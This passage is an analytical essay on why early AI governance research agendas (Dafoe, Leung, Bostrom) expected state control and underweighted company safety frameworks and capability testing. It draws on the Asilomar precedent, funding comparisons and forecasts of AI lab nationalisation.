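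Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, could have served as a precedent for scientists acting first. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

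In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than good laboratory practice, and the highest required a sealed facility. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, while companies followed them voluntarily. Congress debated several bills but passed none. NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

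A researcher who applied this history to AI in 2017 might have expected experts to write graded safeguards, companies to adopt them voluntarily, a government agency to supervise part of the work, and legislators to do little for years. That forecast would have been much closer to what happened after 2023 than a forecast of an Atomic Development Authority for AI. The resemblance is partly deliberate, because Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the grades of precaution that biology laboratories use.

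The comparison was also easy to make. In January 2017, AI researchers held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar itself, and Dafoe mentioned it in his interview. Leung studied three histories for her doctorate, including that of biotechnology.

The precedent from biology would have misled people in other ways. NIH could take away a scientist's grant, but no government agency has that power over a frontier lab, because none pays for most of its research. NIH also relaxed its rules because the danger looked smaller, while Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because its competitors had not made the same promise. Someone who relied on this precedent alone would have expected the voluntary rules to be more stable than they were, and would have had no reason to expect the export controls of 2026.

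### When states would react

Dafoe gave no date by which governments would take control of AI, so the company-led years after about 2022 do not plainly show that he was mistaken. The closest he came to a forecast was that security would "likely dominate" once AI gave a strategic military benefit, and he did not say when that would be.

In her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) studied how states, firms and researchers had dealt with each other as American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography matured. She concluded that such technologies follow a fairly predictable pattern in which states come to depend on firms for the best technology, and later try to stop firms and researchers from spreading it to foreign rivals. For AI, she predicted that the law would constrain companies more, that they would face more pressure to serve national defence, and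 that the state would probably exert more control through tools such as export controls.

A year earlier she had argued that companies should lead AI governance. That was advice, so it is compatible with her thesis's prediction that the state would gain power. The thesis does weaken the idea that the field's interest in states came from nuclear weapons, because she based her prediction on three other technologies.

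She had good reason to think that governments were paying attention. A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and over 50,000 by the time she was writing. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that it might extend export controls to emerging technologies, and the longest section of its list of those technologies was about AI.

She also described how a company could resist. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones, and Google decided not to renew its contract. According to the 2019 slides, Dafoe, Leung and two colleagues were studying at about this time how the American government and AI companies could influence each other, so they presumably did not think the answer was obvious.

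When the American government took firmer action in 2026, it did so largely because new models had become good at hacking. This roughly fits Dafoe's sequence, in which AI gains strategic value and then the state takes an interest. So there is little evidence that he or Leung expected states to act much sooner than they did. They may have expected this privately, but they did not specify the timing in their published work.

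### Private money

Dafoe and Leung both understood that companies had the money. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that AlphaGo had surprised people partly because DeepMind had put a lot of talent and resources into Go without outsiders realising. Leung noted that Amazon had spent $16.1 billion on research and development in 2017 and Alphabet $13.9 billion. She put the American government's investments in autonomous and unmanned systems in the 2019 budget at $5.3 billion. The comparison overstates the companies' advantage because their figures cover every kind of research, but she was right that the state had never matched them in AI.

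The amounts investors later spent were much harder to foresee. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis in which AI accounted for about 38 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some economists dispute the calculation, but even half that share would have seemed far-fetched in 2018.

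Knowing the cost in advance might have made predictions worse. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop, lists past American projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of the country's GDP (about $20 billion in 2018). The government led 78 percent of them. A researcher who knew that AI would cost far more than $20 billion could reasonably have concluded that only a government would pay for it. To predict correctly, the researcher would also have needed to know that investors would accept the risk.

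Private money therefore helps to explain why governments did not need to take over AI development, but it is a weaker explanation of why the agendas contain so little about company self-governance. Dafoe and Leung already knew that companies led the field, so it was worth asking what rules those companies would write for themselves, whether they spent $10 billion or $500 billion.

### The missing middle period

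The AI of 2016 gave researchers little idea of what they would later have to govern. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), director Ben Garfinkel recalls that the most impressive systems when GovAI was founded were "more or less toys". They were scientific marvels with little practical significance, and nobody knew whether progress would ever matter outside the laboratory. Leung submitted her thesis five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, but her examples of increasingly general AI were programs that played Atari games, Go and StarCraft.

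Dafoe came closer to imagining a modern language model. He told Wiblin and Harris that a machine able to make sense of the internet could draw on a huge amount of human knowledge, from Shakespeare to physics textbooks, and that it could read very fast and never forget anything. He also said that training a system took millions of times as much computing power as running it, so the computers that had trained the first artificial general intelligence might then run 10 million copies of it.

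However, he discussed this as a reason human-level AI might arrive suddenly. In the same interview, he distinguished the dangers AI could already cause in 2017, such as mass surveillance and unemployment, from those that would come from AI that matched or surpassed people in particular fields or in everything.

GPT-3 was somewhere between a toy and a superintelligence. It could write a plausible essay but often got simple sums wrong, and companies went on to sell models like it for years. Dangerous-capability evaluations are most useful in this long middle period, when a model is general enough to surprise its developer but not obviously superhuman. A researcher who expected AI to pass through this period quickly would have seen less need for regular testing.

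The agendas' failure to foresee general models explains their neglect of capability tests better than nuclear history or private money does. But people could think of testing without picturing such a model. Tutt compared algorithms to medicines in 2016, and Brundage and colleagues recommended red teaming in 2018. The failure to foresee general models therefore mainly explains why nobody expected testing to become so important.

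It would also be unfair to demand much more foresight about model capabilities, which specialists still find difficult to predict even a few years ahead. GovAI reports that when its researchers asked experts about biological risks, language models had already passed some capability thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030.

### Extreme risks and ideal institutions

Dafoe wrote his agenda for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes. If that purpose explains what he left out, then what the same researchers wrote for other purposes should be more practical.

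*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt only with near-term misuse, came much closer to later policy than Dafoe's agenda did. Dafoe co-wrote it in the same year as the agenda, with the same knowledge of AI and interest in nuclear history. He was only one of 26 authors, and may have had little to do with its practical parts. Still, this comparison is the best evidence for any of the six explanations, because most of the other possible causes were present in both cases.

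Dafoe also had a principled reason to spend time on unlikely events. One of his 2019 slides quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi saw about a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. A researcher who follows Szilard will write mostly about disasters that probably won't happen, so the work will usually turn out wrong if read as a forecast.

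By 2019 Dafoe had added a fourth part to his division of the field, for turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". The project he presented under this heading was the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as $1 trillion a year. Companies would make this commitment voluntarily, but it concerns wealth in the distant future rather than the safety of models they would soon release.

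The interest in ideal institutions explains the omission better than the focus on extreme risk. Someone who starts from the best possible world order and works backwards will consider a company's testing schedule last, if at all. Extreme risk alone cannot explain the omission, because companies wrote their safety frameworks with extreme risks in mind, including biological weapons and runaway self-improvement. Temporary measures were also within Dafoe's scope, since he asked what advice researchers could give AI labs "now and at key moments in the future".

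Bostrom's later work supports this. He, Dafoe and Flynn had considered a single global authority in their paper on superintelligence. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes that companies build AGI under rules set by their home government, with shares that people and governments worldwide can buy. Bostrom describes the present situation as a rough version of this model. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and argues that a strong new international agency might take years or decades to create.

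When Bostrom looked for an arrangement that might work soon, he chose one centred on companies. This idea was much easier to think of in 2025, when companies already led the field and he could see how they behaved. In the paper's preamble, he wrote that he did not have "a very high level of conviction" in the model and wanted people to be able to compare it with others. His choice was more a change of emphasis than an admission that he had been wrong.

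### Researchers who helped to make the policies

Several people from the early field joined AI companies before those companies adopted the policies. Dafoe joined DeepMind about three years before it published its safety framework, and Leung became OpenAI's governance lead 18 months before OpenAI published its own. The agenda's acknowledgements also name Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

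Their ideas also reached officials. In January 2021 the investor Matthew Clifford discussed Leung's "superb" thesis with her in a podcast episode, *Jade Leung* (2021). Two years later he helped prepare the Bletchley summit as the prime minister's representative. The conversation may have had no effect on British policy, but it shows how small this circle of people was.

GovAI's researchers receive a growing number of requests for advice from governments and from companies writing safety policies. In 2025 GovAI trained 74 people on its three-month fellowships, and people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute.

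It is harder to know how different policy would have been without these people, and Dafoe has given reasons on both sides. In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, he emphasised that much depends in a crisis on who is in the room and which ideas they bring. But he also said that technology merely opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". If competition is that powerful, companies would probably have needed some way to reassure governments and customers about dangerous models, no matter whom they employed. People outside the Oxford group also did much of the work, including the testers who examined GPT-4 and the officials who negotiated with companies at the White House.

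The early researchers probably influenced the details more than the direction. A framework with thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research reflects their concerns, whereas a company left to itself might have written mostly about privacy and offensive language. Dafoe and GovAI both have an interest in believing that the field mattered, so their accounts need independent support. The dates and job titles support the claim that the researchers were involved, but don't show how much difference they made.

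This is a weak explanation of the missed prediction, because Dafoe would have had to foresee his own career to use it in 2018. But it does suggest that the authors had more influence over company policy than a reader of their agendas would expect.

### Whether there was anything to get wrong

One objection is that nobody failed to predict anything, because a research agenda contains questions, not forecasts. Dafoe's preface supports this objection, which is a good answer to anyone who accuses him of wrongly predicting a world government for AI.

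Published work may also give a poor picture of what people thought. *Advanced AI Governance*, which covers research from well beyond the early years, estimates that it includes at best about 70 percent of the work on many questions, partly because much important work is unpublished. Someone in Oxford may, for example, have written a memo in 2017 about company testing policies that outsiders have never seen.

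But the objection does not apply to Leung or Hogarth. Leung wrote that her model let her make predictions, and Hogarth predicted a new kind of geopolitics. Both expected states to become more important.

Dafoe's agenda also fell short as a list of questions. He wanted to include those that could turn out to be pivotal, and one of them was what a company should promise to do if it found that its model was dangerous. But he gave company self-governance only two sentences in a footnote. If researchers had spent five years studying how to set a threshold, they might have shown Anthropic that nobody could reliably measure the sixfold safety margin in its first framework.

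This is easy to say in hindsight. In 2018 about a dozen people were studying a subject that touched on war, employment, surveillance and the long-term future, and hundreds of questions must have looked as promising as this one. It is fair to say they gave too little attention to companies they already knew were in the lead, but they did not make a confident prediction that turned out to be wrong.

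### Whether the agendas were early

The other objection is that the early agendas were right about states, just early. Leung's thesis best supports this. Since 2019, AI companies have faced new laws and pressure from the Pentagon, and in June 2026 the American government used export controls, the tool she had named, against Anthropic. Her prediction that researchers would lose political influence is harder to judge.

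The dispute with the Pentagon also made people take state control more seriously. jhallard recalls in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials had threatened to change Anthropic's terms by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the confrontation brought into public view a question that had mostly been confined to AI safety researchers, classified discussions and speculative scenarios. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* concludes that there is no predictable balance between AI companies and the American state.

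The workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* produced the most careful forecast. Its organisers asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American policy about the first AI system able to make AI research ten times as fast, and told them to assume that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035. The project counted as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped and the government acquired the finished model.

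On average, the participants gave this a 34 percent chance. The policy experts were more inclined to expect it, at 40 percent, than the forecasters, at 28. They divided the total among five routes:

| Route to a government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government leads a group of laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% |
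| The government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

Nationalisation makes up only about an eighth of the total. The participants thought the government would prefer less coercive methods, which would let it use the skills of people in private companies. They were also very unsure, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent.

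Part of the difficulty was that past innovations supported different predictions about who would lead AI development, depending on which ones people compared it to. The organisers grouped 35 past American innovations and found that the government had led 23 percent of the important AI developments, 40 percent of technologies with uses across the whole economy, 57 percent of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, and 78 percent of the very large projects. AI belongs in all these groups. A researcher in 2018 would have expected the state to lead if they thought of AI as the next Manhattan Project, but companies to lead if they looked at the history of AI itself. Discussion did little to settle the question, and the participants' final estimates were very close to their first ones.

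Other forecasts vary about as much. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that deadline has not yet passed. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) showed a 20 percent chance of this happening before 2029, based on 82 forecasters. In 2026 Octagon AI listed a prediction market at 40 percent for a similar event before 2030. The higher figure might mean that the disputes of 2026 changed people's minds, but the later deadline and different rules could account for some of the gap.

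State control could also come for reasons that nobody in the early field emphasised. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors lose faith in them. New models lose their value within months, so a company has little time to earn back what it spent on them. Dafoe expected the state to act because AI had become too powerful to leave alone, but under this proposal it would take over because AI had failed as a business.

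Bostrom considers the opposite danger, that AI companies will succeed too well. He thinks they may be more exposed to nationalisation than weapons manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people and taking work from many others. He opposes nationalising them, partly because a project owned by the United States would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere.

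These forecasts make it reasonable to call the early interest in states premature, but they do not yet prove it right. Anyone who predicts state control without giving a date can always claim to be early. A fairer test is whether a government decides which frontier models developers train. By December 2026 no government was known to do so, and the workshop's participants thought it more likely than not that the American government would not be doing so when the first system of the kind they considered appeared.

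Even if a government does take charge, it will face an important problem that the early agendas left out. Officials running their own AI project would have to find out what each new model could do and decide which abilities were too dangerous to release or keep developing. The American officials responsible for classified hacking tests under the June 2026 order already face this problem, as did the companies that wrote the first safety frameworks.
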